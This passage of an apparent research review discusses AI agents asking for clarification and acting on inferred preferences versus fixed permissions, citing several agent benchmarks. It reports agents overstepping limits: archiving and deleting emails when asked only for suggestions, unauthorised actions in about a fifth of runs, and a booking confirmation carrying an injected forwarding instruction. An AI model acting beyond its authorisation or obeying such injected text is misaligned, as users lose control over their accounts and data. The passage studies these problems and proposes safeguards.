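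Newer models do not ask reliably either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Only 24% of the 609 questions across all the models concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and the rest concerned no requirement.

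In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers to agents' questions conflicted with the task. Agents that received such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Harder tasks may account for some of that gap, but an agent that assumes every answer resolves its doubt will overestimate the value of asking.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which gaps in instructions agents notice. They ran five models on 48 computer tasks, each with one complete set of instructions and six incomplete versions. They also varied the harness (the software that gives a model its context and tools), for 20,160 runs in total. The table shows the shares of runs that finished the task, that stayed within its limits, and that did both.

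| Instructions | Finished | Within limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent without a goal usually fails to finish, which the user will notice. An agent without clear limits finishes about as often as usual, so the user may never learn that it opened a file it shouldn't have. The last row is a harsh test, because nobody had told the agents the rules they were scored against. The row above it is a fairer test, and more than half of the runs there also broke a limit.

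Agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth, so how often an agent asks depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. Nobody answered these questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if each one that asked had gone on to perform as it did with complete instructions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits were missing.

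Training can make agents ask for clarification more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge the value of clarification. The agent asked questions on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it was right about whether a question was needed 83.95% of the time. An agent that asked about every instruction would score 100% on the first measure, but the second would count its unnecessary questions as errors.

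Agents can also state an assumption and carry on, a response that *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts separately from asking and from failing to notice the gap. An assistant might write, "I've held the JetBlue flight until tonight, assuming you still prefer it." If the assumption is right, the user doesn't have to answer a question, and if it's wrong, she can correct it unless the action is irreversible.

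### Knowing what someone wants is not permission

An agent may be sure of what someone wants and still lack the authority to do it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. It judged her preferences correctly, since none of those emails mattered to her, but she had asked only for suggestions.

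The rule for asking doesn't account for this problem if it counts only bad outcomes, because asking then seems like a waste of time when p is near zero. The rule would have to count acting without permission as a harm in itself, since Emily loses control of her inbox even if she would have made every deletion herself.

Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Agents could complete each task properly, but the software did not block unauthorised actions. Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Ordinary pressures in the task led to violations more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%).

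Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. Consulting may not have caused the difference, since agents may consult more on some tasks or be more careful in other ways. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a hurried person might approve one without reading it.

An agent still has to fill in details, or it could do very little. *MobileGrail* (2026) illustrates the limit with a booking confirmation. If the user asks the agent to add an event to her calendar, the agent may take the event's address from the confirmation, because that is a detail of a task she authorised. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward her itinerary to an outside address, the agent must not comply, because that would be a new task.

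### The case for fixed limits

Some researchers therefore want to keep permissions outside the agent's model of the user. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, notes that "Handle my travel" doesn't set a spending limit or settle whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. It proposes turning such requests into limits that software can enforce, such as which accounts the agent may use, how much it may spend and when its authority expires. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what the user said, what the agent infers and what the agent may do. The system applies its fixed policies to the inferred request and authorises whatever remains.

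With a fixed limit, the agent solves a narrower problem:

choose the permitted action with the highest expected reward.

An agent can use inferred preferences to choose among permitted actions, but not to expand what is permitted. If the traveller sets a ceiling of $400, the assistant may use her tastes to choose among flights within that limit. It may also tell her about a perfect flight at $410, but it can't buy that flight just because it is confident she would agree.

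The main argument for this arrangement is that the limit holds even when the preference model is wrong. A robot whose model lacks a relevant feature can be confident and wrong, and may repeat the same error in every decision. Text from other people can also distort an inference, as the booking confirmation shows. A user can also check a spending ceiling far more easily than an estimate of her tastes.

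Fixed limits have the same drawback as obedience. If the $410 flight is the last one home and the traveller is asleep, an assistant that respects the ceiling leaves her stranded. She also set the ceiling with certain trips in mind, so under inverse reward design it too is only evidence of what she wants. But an agent that wrongly infers an extra restriction can usually ask her to lift it, while one that wrongly infers an extra permission may act before she knows. This is a reason to let the agent tighten a limit by inference but let only the user loosen one, perhaps by naming exceptions in advance.

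Permissions can also protect people other than the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey, notes that permissions must sometimes work against what the user wants. An employee may want her agent to read a colleague's salary file, but even if the agent infers this correctly, neither she nor the agent has the right to open it.

### Testing override, qualify and inform

To settle how much weight an agent should give to inferred preferences, researchers would need to study real cases where those preferences conflict with instructions. People could use a booking assistant for several weeks to book their own trips to suit their own tastes. Whenever a request conflicted with the assistant's prediction, the researchers would ask the person, before she saw any booking, whether she had meant the request and why. She might have made a mistake, the assistant might have misunderstood her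 words, her tastes might have changed, or she might have had a reason that the assistant's model of her preferences left out.

Let s be the share of conflicts in which the inferred choice turns out to be the one she wants. If the assistant can't ask, overriding her lowers the average cost when

s × cost of following a mistaken request > (1 − s) × cost of overriding a deliberate one.

If overriding a deliberate request is four times as bad, s must exceed 80%. The researchers should measure s separately for routine and unusual trips, because missing features are more likely to matter on unusual ones. They should also ask people how much they mind being overruled even when the assistant is right, which Milli and colleagues' model doesn't include.

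Researchers could use the same recordings to learn when a weaker role for inference is enough. If a short question or a stated assumption catches most mistaken requests with little trouble, inference should only qualify the instruction, by prompting the assistant to check before acting. If most conflicts come from reasons that the model lacks, inference should only inform the instruction, by filling in details the person left open. To test the case for fixed limits, the researchers should include some inferred choices that exceed a spending ceiling or use an account she hasn't approved, and count those bookings as violations even when she likes the result.
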